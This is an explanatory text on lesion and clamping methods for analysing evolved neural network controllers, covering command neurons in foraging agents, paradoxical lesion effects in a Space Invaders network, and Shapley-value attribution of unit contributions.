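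where $b_i$ is a constant, $w_i$ is the weight from the command neuron, and $c$ is the command neuron's state, 0 or 1. The constant stands in for all the other interneurons, a simplification that ignores their possible joint role in the memory.

Motor $i$ therefore receives a constant input of $b_i$ during grazing and $b_i + w_i$ during exploration. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues describe this as two networks that share one set of units. The networks have the same connections from the sensors and between the motors, and differ only in how easily each motor switches on.

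A made-up example shows why this is enough to change the behaviour. A motor for turning right has a threshold of 0.5 and receives +1.0 if there is an item to the right, +1.5 if there is a wall ahead, and −0.8 if the command neuron is active.

| What the agent senses | Command neuron silent (grazing) | Command neuron active (exploration) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0: goes straight | −0.8: goes straight |
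| Item to the right | 1.0: turns | 0.2: goes straight |
| Wall ahead | 1.5: turns | 0.7: turns |

The agent turns towards the item only when the command neuron is silent, but it turns at the wall in both modes, as the real agents do. The connection from the item probe always has the same weight, but during exploration its signal is too weak to overcome the inhibition from the command neuron.

Only command weights above −1.0 and up to −0.5 give the pattern in the table. At −0.3, the item would still produce a sum of 0.7, so the agent would turn towards it in both modes. At −1.2, the wall would produce a sum of only 0.3, so the agent would no longer turn at walls while exploring.

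The command neuron adds the same amount whatever the agent senses, so it cannot reverse a sensor's effect. If an item to the right makes the right-turn motor more likely to switch on during grazing, this mechanism alone cannot cause the same item to make that motor less likely to switch on during exploration. The command neuron can only control whether the item affects the motor's output.

This also helps explain why the agents could eat properly in both modes. They tell food from poison through direct connections from the sensory units to the motors, which evolved early in the runs. The command neuron leaves these connections unchanged, so the agents can still eat properly after a switch as long as the neuron's effect on the eating motor is too small to change whether that motor turns on. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues cite work on a similar mechanism in the crab's ventilatory system, where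 a command neuron changes how excitable other neurons are.

Any binary unit lets us describe the controller as two networks, one for each of the unit's states, so this description alone does not make a unit a command neuron. A controller with 41 interneurons could be described as $2^{41}$ networks, one for each combination of their states. The command neuron stands out because its state usually lasts for several steps and its two networks produce clearly different behaviour. A unit that flickered on and off would not keep either network in place long enough to produce a behavioural mode.

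A further test of the account is to cut the command neuron's outgoing connections one at a time. In the example above, cutting its connection to the right-turn motor should make an exploring agent turn towards items on the right while still ignoring those on the left. Cutting the connection to the left-turn motor should do the opposite. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) later extended the lesion analysis of evolved controllers to individual connections and used it to identify a network's main functional backbone.

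## Why clamping one unit at a time can miss the cause

A unit can contribute to a behaviour even if clamping it alone changes nothing, because its effect can depend on what other units are doing.

Some made-up switches show how easily this happens. Suppose a foraging agent explores whenever a certain unit is on, and grazes otherwise. This unit receives +1 from each of one, two or three interneurons, which are all active outside the food zone and all silent inside it. The interneurons don't affect one another. Clamping a single interneuron then has these effects:

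| Interneurons | Threshold | The agent explores when | One held silent | One held active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | A is active | Always grazes | Always explores |
| A and B | 0.5 | At least one is active | Normal behaviour | Always explores |
| A and B | 1.5 | Both are active | Always grazes | Normal behaviour |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | At least two are active | Normal behaviour | Normal behaviour |

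Two units show *redundancy* when either is enough to produce the behavior. Silencing one changes nothing because the other takes over, so an experimenter who only made lesions would dismiss both. Clamping either one active reveals its effect, which is another reason to clamp in both directions.

When the agent needs both units to explore, silencing either one stops exploration. Each unit then looks like the sole cause, and an experimenter who adds up the two losses counts the same behaviour twice. Clamping one unit active has no effect, because it cannot start exploration without the other.

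When three units control grazing by majority rule, clamping any one of them on or off does not reveal its role. All three units therefore appear irrelevant in the screen, although silencing any two together would make the agent graze all its life.

In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues built a ten-neuron network that included such cases and measured its performance by the activity of neuron 10. Lesioning one neuron at a time failed to detect the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, which were involved in redundant interactions. Neurons 2 and 3 changed how neuron 8 responded to its input only when both were on. Scoring neurons by their recorded activity, instead of lesioning them, gave neuron 9 a high score because its activity rose and fell with performance, even though it contributed nothing.

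### Interneurons that are harmless one by one

Only the command neuron mattered in the mean-clamp screen of the S-type agent, but the screen may have missed a joint effect of multiple neurons. Two manuscripts of the foraging paper differ on what the other interneurons do.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues write in their October 1999 manuscript that these interneurons jointly drive the memory, but that clamping *any* one of them to its average did no significant harm. They warn that replacing them all with one constant unit is only a first approximation and "will not work in reality".

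In a later manuscript, which carries the reference of the 2001 journal issue, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues write that clamping *all* the other interneurons did no significant harm. They write that these interneurons "merely set the bias", and they omit the earlier warning.

If "all" means all at once, this experiment would settle the disagreement, because it would remove every joint fluctuation, and an agent that still scored well could not depend on them. But "all" may simply mean "each of", since the later manuscript's figure and caption still describe clamping each interneuron in turn. Neither manuscript gives results for a simultaneous clamp, so the disagreement remains unsettled.

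A calculation shows why the published screen cannot settle it. In the earlier made-up example of the memory, the silent command neuron received a fluctuating input with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it restarted when the input exceeded 1. Suppose ten interneurons supply this fluctuation in equal, independent shares. Clamping $k$ of them at their means leaves the average unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1 - k/10}$. If the input stays roughly normal, the memory changes as follows:

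| Interneurons clamped at their means | Standard deviation of the input | Chance of restarting per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 6.3 steps |
| 1 | 0.95 | 14.6% | 6.9 steps |
| 5 | 0.71 | 7.9% | 12.7 steps |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Never restarts |

Clamping one interneuron lengthens the average wait by about half a step, which might not noticeably affect fitness. Clamping all ten at once leaves the agent grazing for the rest of its life after its first meal. The interneurons could therefore drive the whole memory even if clamping each one separately showed no noticeable effect.

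However, direct connections from the sensors and feedback from the motor units also cause fluctuations in the real command neuron. These inputs might be enough to restart it, in which case the later manuscript is right.

To find out, an experimenter could clamp all the other interneurons at their mean activity at the same time, then measure both fitness and the lengths of the command neuron's silent periods. These lengths are the more sensitive measure, because the agent might still collect almost as much food if its memory lasted somewhat longer.

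### Agents with the food in the middle of the arena

The 1999 manuscript also describes agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the arena rather than against a wall, and that explored by walking diagonally. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that these agents still changed between apparently different modes, but that no single neuron was responsible. They suspected that such agents have several command neurons and left the question for further study.

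The diagonal walk makes sense for this task because an agent that runs straight and turns at walls can end up circling the edge of the arena, passing through a zone in the corner but never one in the middle.

The later manuscript omits these agents, and neither version reports measurements of them. In his review of the original foraging task, Ruppin attributes the change of mode to the command neuron "or a few such neurons", which does allow for more than one switch.

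A switch spread over several units would explain the result, and so would the majority rule above. Another possibility is that the index for overall turning fails to detect the switch. The agent can only turn by 90 degrees, so to walk diagonally it has to alternate left and right turns, turning on at least half of all steps. That is about twice the rate of the SP-type agent when its command neuron was clamped silent. The index, which is low during exploration in the other agents, would therefore be high if this agent explored diagonally, and an experimenter who kept the old definitions could overlook a working switch. Coverage would still work as a measure, since a staircase path across a square of 15 by 15 cells visits only 29 of them, a coverage of 0.13.

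The diagonal walk may also interfere with clamping. To alternate its turns, the agent probably needs a record of which way it last turned, and a unit that keeps this record must change state repeatedly. If that unit also helps select the mode, holding it constant would disrupt the walk instead of producing clean exploration. This is a guess, but recording the units during a diagonal walk would quickly show which ones alternate.

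### A Space Invaders player that freezes

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied another evolved controller, a network of 19 units that they evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player dodges shots and fires at descending aliens. They compared the results of lesioning every unit one at a time with the results of lesioning units in combination, and worked out why the two disagreed.

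A separate network compressed each screen image to six numbers. The controller received the numbers from two frames, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is travelling. It therefore had 12 inputs, numbered −1 to −12, as well as one hidden unit and six outputs, one for each possible action. Evolution could add or remove units and connections and change the connection weights. The finished network had 51 active connections.

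This network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. It scored 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game, and 129 when they shuffled its weights. So the network did use its input from the game, although not very well.

They then lesioned every unit and every connection, 70 in all, one at a time. To lesion a unit, they cut all its connections. They tested each lesion in 512 trials of 16 games, or 8,192 games, for a total of more than 570,000 games.

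Removing input −1 or input −9 did more damage than removing any other unit, and removing most units did very little. Unit 0 was one of the harmless ones, yet the most damaging connection to cut was the one from unit 0 to itself. Cutting that connection alone crippled the player, but cutting it along with the unit's ten other connections did almost nothing. The network could not learn or adapt during the tests, so recovery cannot explain the difference.

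#### Why the second cut repairs the first

The six outputs compete to determine the next action, and unit 0 stands for "no action". The explanation that Fakhar and Hilgetag give runs as follows:

1. Input −1 drives unit 4, one of the actions the network chooses most often. Input −4 drives unit 0.
2. The two inputs tend to move in opposite directions, so unit 4 loses support when unit 0 gains it.
3. In the intact network, unit 0 inhibits itself through its self-connection. This keeps it below unit 4, and the agent goes on playing.
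4. Without the self-connection, nothing restrains unit 0. When input −1 weakens, unit 0 wins the competition and the agent stands still.
5. If the connection from input −4 to unit 0 is missing too, unit 0 has too little drive to win, and the agent plays again.

A made-up version with numbers shows that four units are enough to produce this. Let unit 4 have an activity of 0.6, and let unit 0 have a bias of −1, an input of +2 from input −4, and a self-connection of −2. Its activity $x$ settles where

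$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - 1 - 2x)}}$$

which gives $x = 0.5$. Removing the relevant terms gives the other values:

| Connections cut | Unit 0 in the example | Winner in the example | Score of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Unit 4 | Normal |
| Self-connection | 0.73 | Unit 0, "no action" | Falls sharply |
| Input −4 to unit 0 | 0.20 | Unit 4 | Hardly changes |
| Both | 0.27 | Unit 4 | Recovers |

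Removing all of unit 0 is harmless for the same reason. It cuts both the self-connection and the input that made the self-connection necessary. This leaves only the unit's bias, which is −0.9 in the real network and presumably too low to win.

According to the paper, unit 0 takes the *maximum* of its weighted inputs, whereas the example above adds them up. If that is literally true, a negative self-connection could not offset a positive input, so the exact arithmetic of the inhibition needs checking. The code is public, so recording unit 0's total input before and after each cut should settle this. The lesion results do not depend on the answer.

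#### What each single lesion suggested

The self-connection mostly cancels an input that the agent would be better off without, but cutting it alone suggests that it is the most important part of the game-playing machinery. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement costly because evolution counteracted the harmful input instead of removing it. A large effect from a single lesion can therefore be real and still mislead us about what the connection does.

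Unit 0 ranked first in an analysis of many combined lesions, although removing it alone suggests that it doesn't matter. An active clamp would probably also have drawn attention to it. If the unit were held at its maximum, it would often win the competition and the agent would stand still. That would not make it a command neuron, because it is an output and the clamp would directly impose an action. But the experimenter would know that the network has to keep this unit under control, and could look for what controls it.

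Similarly, removing unit 4 improved the score, yet cutting its connection from input −1 was one of the more damaging lesions. The paper does not trace the cause, but this is another reason not to infer a unit's role from its removal alone.

A second measurement seemed to support the misleading ranking. The researchers calculated how strongly the activity of each pair of units was correlated, and how much each single lesion changed these correlations. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more. This agreement doesn't confirm the ranking, because both measurements came from removing one element at a time and so could miss the same causes.

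#### Paradoxical lesions in animals

A *paradoxical lesion effect* occurs when a second lesion restores what a first one destroyed. The best-known case is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague described in cats in 1966. Damage to the visual cortex on one side left a cat unresponsive to things on the opposite side, and further damage in the midbrain restored some of the response.

One theory is that two regions compete by inhibiting each other. The first lesion leaves one of them with too much influence, and the second removes that influence. Living brains can also reorganise after an injury, which makes the theory hard to test. Fakhar and Hilgetag produced the effect in a network with fixed weights, so competition can cause it without reorganisation, though this does not prove that the cats recovered for this reason.

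#### How far the result goes

The network plays poorly. It scores 337 points, while people average 1,652, which puts it about an eighth of the way from random play to human play. Among older learning programs, one scored 271, another 581 and a later version of the second 1,976. Because the network's score is so low, a lesion that reduced it to random play would lower its score by just 189 points, and variation between games could hide smaller contributions.

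This example also comes from just one network, the highest scorer from 32 runs of the evolutionary process. It won with 1,300 points but averaged 337 in later tests, which suggests that the winning score was largely luck. The researchers did not lesion the other 31 candidates, so nobody knows how often evolution produces a brake like this one. They found more paradoxical pairs in the same network, but the number depends on a cut-off they chose arbitrarily.

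None of this affects the main point, because one clear counterexample is enough. Testing all 70 elements separately, with thousands of games each, still gave the wrong picture of a network with one hidden unit. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had likewise concluded from their own evolved agents, in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, that even simple systems require lesioning elements in combination.

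### The Donkey Kong transistors

A similar experiment on a computer chip partly motivated Fakhar and Hilgetag. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether each method led to the right understanding.

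"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation that reproduces all 3,510 of a chip's transistors and their connections. It treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The study disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
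|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |

Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the three games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and any program may use that circuit. Whether a game needs the transistor to start up reveals little about what the transistor does, and the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

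The Space Invaders network had a different problem, in which a harmless lesion concealed an important unit. Here, the lesions correctly identify parts that a game needs, but the experimenter mistakenly names those parts after the game. More lesions of the same kind would not correct this mistake. Disabling transistors in pairs would reveal redundant circuits, but the experimenter would still classify adders by which game crashes without them.

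### What single lesions are still good for

The microprocessor experiment is less damaging to the search for command neurons than it first appears, partly because it did not test sufficiency. Holding a supposed Donkey Kong transistor on will not make the chip run Donkey Kong, so the transistor would fail the test that the foragers' command neuron passed. Most of the 1,560 transistors that every game needs are probably like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's car, which is needed for anything to happen but does not determine what happens.

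The games were also an awkward choice of behaviour. A game is a program that the processor reads from memory, and the same circuits carry out the instructions of every game, so there was little reason to expect any part of the chip to specialise in one of them. Exploration and grazing, by contrast, arise from the controller's own weights. The simulation was also too slow for actual play, so "behaviour" meant only whether a game started, which is an even cruder measure than fitness.

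Jonas and Kording make some of these points themselves. They write that lesions could have given more meaningful results if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. They also accept that removing one neuron can have marked effects in simpler systems, as with single interneurons in the worm *C. elegans* or the H1 neuron in the fly. Recording did no better than lesioning on their chip. The activity of five transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none was directly involved in setting it.

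But they are not convinced that locating a function amounts to understanding it. Even if disabling the whole graphics chip showed that it handles graphics, they would count this as only a first step. By one standard they discuss, researchers understand a part when they can describe its inputs, outputs and operation well enough to replace it with an artificial one. The foraging study nearly meets this standard for the S-type command neuron, since the agent kept most of its fitness when the mounted model replaced the unit.

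Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions to test hypotheses rather than to draw maps of which part does what. They cite work by Inagaki and colleagues on mice that had to remember a decision during a delay. Activity in part of the motor cortex persisted throughout the delay, and the researchers combined a computational model with brief disturbances of that area. After a disturbance, the activity usually returned to its previous course, but occasionally it moved to the pattern for the other choice, and the mouse then made the wrong decision. Permanently silencing the area could have shown that the mice needed it, but not that activity there settles into one of two states.

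## Clamping several units at once and dividing the credit

An experimenter has to lesion units in combination to find causes that single lesions miss, but the results are hard to interpret. Ten units have 1,024 combinations of lesioned and intact, and it is hard to see what unit 7 contributes from a list of 1,024 fitness scores.

Eytan Ruppin and his colleagues in Tel Aviv developed two ways to turn such a list into one number per unit, and used both on evolved foragers. The *performance prediction algorithm* finds the numbers that best predict how the agent will perform after a new combination of lesions. *Shapley analysis* takes a formula from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners and applies it to the units of a network.

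### Fitting contributions to random lesions

*Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki et al., 2000) introduced the performance prediction algorithm. The experimenter lesions random sets of units and measures the agent's performance after each one. A list $m$ records which units are lesioned, with $m_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is intact and $m_i = 0$ if it is lesioned. The performance $p_m$ is the agent's fitness in state $m$ as a fraction of the intact agent's fitness.

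The algorithm looks for a contribution $c_i$ for each unit and a function $f$. Adding up the contributions of the intact units gives $m \cdot c$, and $f$ converts this sum into a predicted performance. The best choice of $c$ and $f$ has the smallest average squared error over all $2^N$ combinations:

$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m}\left[f(m \cdot c) - p_m\right]^2$$

The absolute values of the contributions add up to 1. The function $f$ can be any smooth function that never decreases, on the assumption that losing more important units never improves performance. If an agent copes with the loss of a few minor units and then collapses, $f$ is flat at the top and steep lower down.

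Neither $c$ nor $f$ is known at the start, so the algorithm fits them in turn:

1. Give every unit a random contribution.
2. Keep the contributions fixed and fit $f$.
3. Keep $f$ fixed and adjust the contributions, then rescale them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing or a set number of rounds has passed.

Step 2 begins with *isotonic regression*, which finds the sequence closest to the data whose values never decrease. Suppose four lesioned networks have sums of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and performances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.95. Performance drops from 0.4 to 0.2, so the method replaces both values with their average, giving 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.95. The algorithm then draws a smooth curve through these values.

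Step 3 trains the contributions as the weights of a single artificial neuron whose response curve is $f$. Roughly, the units left intact in a lesioned network gain credit if the network performed better than predicted and lose credit if it performed worse.

The formula covers every combination, but the algorithm minimises the error only over the lesions the experimenter has carried out. The experimenter can then test the predictions with further lesions.

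### The test on a hand-built network

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the ten-unit network described earlier, which has redundant units and a pair that changes how unit 8 responds. They trained the algorithm on 64 of the 1,024 combinations, using either light damage, where each unit had at most a 20 per cent chance of being lesioned, or heavy damage, where the chance was above 90 per cent.

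The fit settled after ten rounds. It assigned credit to units 4, 5 and 6, which single lesions had missed, and did not credit unit 9, whose activity merely accompanied good performance. It also detected a slight effect of feedback from unit 10, the output. This kind of data can reveal redundancy because some of the random sets remove a unit's backup, so losing the unit itself then makes a difference.

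The researchers then predicted performance for 230 combinations covering every degree of damage, and the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.9978. Neither single lesions nor activity records offer a straightforward way to make such predictions.

### Three evolved foragers

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues next analysed three successful foragers with evolved controllers. One had a position sensor, and the other two relied on feedback from their motor units for memory. They tested the predictions on 100 combinations of lesions for each controller.

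| Controller | Contribution of motor units | Correlation of predicted and actual performance | Localization index |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | Near zero | 0.9999 | 0.56 |
| With motor feedback, smaller network | Substantial | 0.9922 | 0.35 |
| With motor feedback, larger network | Substantial | 0.9967 | 0.47 |

The command neuron received a high contribution in all three. The contributions of the motor units also matched what the researchers already knew about which agents needed motor feedback. (A lesioned motor unit could still move the agent, so these scores reflect only its role in the network's processing.)

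These correlations are impressive, but they do not mean that every prediction was accurate. The test networks ranged from almost intact to almost completely lesioned, so a method that only distinguished light from heavy damage would achieve some correlation. An experimenter who mainly wants to predict the effects of light damage should report the error for lightly lesioned networks separately.

In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues developed the algorithm into *functional contribution analysis*. On evolved controllers, the method produced stable contribution values and predicted the effects of combined lesions significantly better than single-lesion scores did.

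### The localization index

The last column of the table measures how unevenly the units share the credit. If all $N$ units contributed equally, the standard deviation of their contributions would be 0. If one unit did everything, it would be $\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}$, the highest value possible. The *localization index* divides the actual standard deviation by this maximum:

$$L = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } c}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

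It therefore runs from 0, for a task that all units share equally, to 1, for a task that depends on a single unit.

The values in between are easier to read as a number of units. If $k$ units each had an equal share and the others had none, the index would be

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}$$

The first two controllers had ten units that could be lesioned, so an index of 0.56 corresponds to about 2.6 equal contributors, and 0.35 to about 4.8. The third had about twenty such units, and its index of 0.47 corresponds to about 3.9. The units' real contributions were unequal, so these counts are only equivalents.

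Even in the most localized of the three controllers, the command neuron was not the only unit that contributed. This is compatible with its role as a switch, because a forager also needs units that detect when to switch, and the motor units in two of these agents supplied that information. The mean-clamp screen of the S-type agent covered only interneurons, so it could not have shown how much the motor units mattered.

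When an agent has several tasks, the experimenter can repeat the fit for each one and put the results in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each task. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues calculate localization from each column and a unit's *specialization* from each row. For instance, a unit that contributes only to eating would be highly specialized, even if other units also contributed to eating.

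### When several fits are equally good

A small made-up case shows a weakness of fitting. An agent succeeds if unit C is intact and at least one of A and B is intact, and otherwise it fails. All of these contributions predict its performance perfectly, provided $f$ rises from 0 to 1 between the sums in the last two columns:

| A | B | C | Largest sum that fails | Smallest sum that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
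| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 (C alone) | 0.9 (C with A or B) |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 (A and B) | 0.7 (C with A or B) |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 (C alone) | 0.7 (C and A) |

In the last row, B gets three times as much credit as A even though the two units are interchangeable, so a perfect prediction does not guarantee a fair division of credit. Real agents produce graded scores, which constrain the fit more than success or failure does. This may be why the contributions in the evolved controllers were stable.

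Sometimes no set of contributions fits. Suppose a different agent succeeds if A and B are both intact, or if C and D are both intact. The contributions of A and B must then have a larger sum than those of A and C or those of B and D, because both of these pairs fail. The same is true of C and D. The two successful pairs must therefore have a larger total than the two failing pairs. But each total contains all four units exactly once, so the totals are equal, and no rising function of the sum can separate success from failure.

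One solution is to give the pairs their own contributions. If A and B together get 0.5, C and D together get 0.5, and the single units get 0, then the contributions sum to at least 0.5 for every successful combination and to 0 for every failing one.

Ruppin reports that this problem arose in evolved controllers. The original fit worked for the foragers above, but for more complex controllers the method needed terms for functionally important groups of units to predict the effects of combined lesions accurately. He takes this as strong evidence that describing a brain's work as divided among separate regions is a gross oversimplification. In artificial controllers, at least, a list of single-unit contributions can be incomplete even when every lesion has been measured precisely.

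### Shapley values

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fit with a calculation with only one answer. They treat the units as players in a game and the agent's performance as the prize they win together. Their method, *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*, gives each unit its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953.

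Start with every unit lesioned and restore the units one at a time, in some order. Each time, measure how much the performance changes and credit the change to the unit just restored. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the performance with only the units in $S$ intact, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$, then

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\left[v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\right]$$

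The agent that needs C and at least one of A and B has three units and thus six orders. In each order, the unit that completes a working combination gets a credit of 1:

| Order of restoration | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

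Single lesions would give A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 1. The Shapley values show that A and B matter, and matter equally. The agent always fails without C, though C's value of 2/3 could be misread as meaning that the agent can partly do without it. Shapley values divide credit for the result among the units, so an indispensable unit can score below 1.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies four conditions:

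- The values add up to the performance of the intact network (if the completely lesioned network scores 0).
- Interchangeable units get equal values.
- A unit that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If the performance is the sum of two scores, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each score.

The last condition is useful for studying foragers, because their fitness is food eaten minus poison eaten. The experimenter can calculate a unit's value for each count separately to find out whether the unit raises fitness by helping the agent find food or avoid poison.

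Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, prefer Shapley values to fits such as functional contribution analysis because Shapley values rest on explicit conditions and assign a unique contribution to each element. The conditions define exactly what the number means, though they do not prove that this is the right meaning of "importance" for every question.

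### Interactions between pairs

A Shapley value of 1/6 for A does not reveal that B can replace it. To find this out, Kaufman and colleagues compare what two units add together with what each adds when the other is lesioned:

$$I_{ij} = \gamma_{(ij)} - \gamma_{i,\,\text{no } j} - \gamma_{j,\,\text{no } i}$$

Here, $\gamma_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of both units treated as one player, and $\gamma_{i,\,\text{no } j}$ is the value of $i$ in the network without $j$. A positive interaction means *synergy*, in which the pair is worth more than the two units separately, and a negative one means redundancy.

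In the three-unit agent, A is worth 1/2 if B is lesioned, because A and C are both necessary and share the credit. B is also worth 1/2 if A is lesioned. If A and B count as one player, that player and C are both necessary, so the pair is worth 1/2 too. Subtracting the two individual values from the pair's value gives an interaction of 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2, or −1/2. The negative sign is correct because A and B are redundant. The same calculation for A and C gives 1 − 0 − 1/2, or +1/2.

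Interactions can also reveal structure that the Shapley values miss. In the agent that succeeds with either A and B or C and D, every unit has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the four look identical. But A and B have an interaction of +2/3, as do C and D, because they work together. Any two units from different pairs have an interaction of −1/3, because either pair can stand in for the other.

Synergy can also arise when one connection limits the harm done by another. The Space Invaders player had a harmful connection from input −4 to the "no action" unit, and a self-connection that restrained this unit. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values for the whole network, and the harmful input was the only connection with a large negative value. The self-connection had a high positive value, and the two had a strong positive interaction.

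A simplified version with made-up scores shows where these signs come from. The rest of the network stays intact, and the agent scores 0.4 unless the harmful input is present without the brake, in which case it freezes and scores 0.

| Element | Effect of restoring it first | Effect of restoring it second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful input | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Brake | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

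Restoring both has no net effect, so their interaction is 0 − (−0.4) − 0, or +0.4. This "synergy" only means that the brake prevents the damage the input would do alone. The agent would do no worse with both clamped.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also defined the paradoxical lesion effect as a case where an element has a negative value when a second element is lesioned and a positive value when the second is intact. Most of the pairs that met this definition were synergistic.

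#### Writing performance as a sum over groups

The interactions between two units can be extended to larger groups. For the three-unit agent, writing 1 for an intact unit and 0 for a lesioned one gives

$$v = AC + BC - ABC$$

Each term counts only if all its units are intact. The last term corrects for counting success twice when A and B are both intact. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its units, so A gets half of the first term and a third of the last, which gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

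Kaufman and colleagues use such sums to describe how groups of elements contribute, and drop the smallest terms to keep the description readable. They applied the method to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet damage. Every term in the simplified sum contains the gene *RAD18*, so it plays the same part as C in the example. If *RAD18* and *RAD24* are intact but *REV3* and *ELG1* are missing, predicted survival is 17 per cent of normal.

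These are the same kind of terms that the more complex controllers needed. A full sum can describe any network exactly, but for 20 units it would have more than a million terms. The method is useful only if a few terms account for most of the performance.

### How the cost grows

Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring performance with every combination of intact and lesioned units, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Experimenters usually estimate the value instead, by restoring the units in a random sample of orders and averaging each unit's credit. Each order takes at most one measurement per unit and gives one credit for every unit.

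| Units | All combinations | Measurements for 1,000 sampled orders, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 19,000 |
| 41 | 2.2 trillion | 41,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |

For the largest foraging controller, with 41 interneurons, 200 epochs per measurement would take 8.2 million lives. At the speed of the original evolutionary runs, this would be about 33 hours of computing. The full screen of single clamps described earlier takes less than an hour.

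Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used both options on the agents they evolved to count. These agents could eat only after standing still on a food item for an exact number of steps. The researchers tested all combinations of ten neurons, but sampled the combinations of the network's 100 internal connections. To lesion a neuron, they randomised its activity while keeping its average rate, so an "absent" neuron in this game still fires, but at random. As with single clamps, a different lesioning method could produce different scores.

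One minus the localization index measures how widely the work was distributed across the network. This measure rose with the time agents had to wait before eating, so counting to a higher number appears to involve more of the network. For binary networks, the evidence for each of the longest waits comes from only four or five successful agents.

*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. Earlier versions had required measuring or estimating performance under every combination of clamped elements.

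#### How many orders are enough

The sampling error depends on how much a unit's credit varies between orders. In the three-unit example, A gets 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its true value is 0.167 and its credit has a standard deviation of 0.37. A sample of 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.037, and using ten times as many reduces it only to 0.012. Noise in the fitness measurements adds further error.

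*A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* compared values from 1,000 orders per node with those from 10,000 and found a correlation of 1. This supports 1,000 as a starting point, but a network with rare, large effects may need more. The experimenter can check by comparing values calculated from two separate samples.

Pairs take much more computation. The Space Invaders network has 51 connections and therefore 1,275 pairs, and each pair needs a joint value plus the value of each connection when the other is lesioned. Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced the sample from 1,000 orders to 100 for this analysis and accepted less certain results.

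#### Predicting the missing experiments

In animals, it may be possible to test only a few dozen combinations. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments by Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz, who used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and then counted how often the worms found an attractive chemical. Eight pairs can be destroyed or left intact in 256 combinations, but the data covered only 31. Kaufman's team trained a statistical model on these and used it to predict the results for the rest.

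When they left out one measured combination at a time, the model explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation, depending on the chemical. The Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because each value averages many predictions and unbiased errors tend to cancel out. But if the model is systematically wrong about, say, worms that have lost most of their sensory neurons, averaging will not remove that error.

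The ASE pair ranked as the most important for every chemical, as Bargmann and Horvitz had concluded. The ASH pair had a negative value, so on average the worms would find the chemical more easily without it. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

#### Software for larger networks

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source Python package that applies the method to much larger networks. For outputs with thousands of parts, such as the pixels of an image, the package can calculate a map of each unit's contribution to every part instead of a single score per unit.

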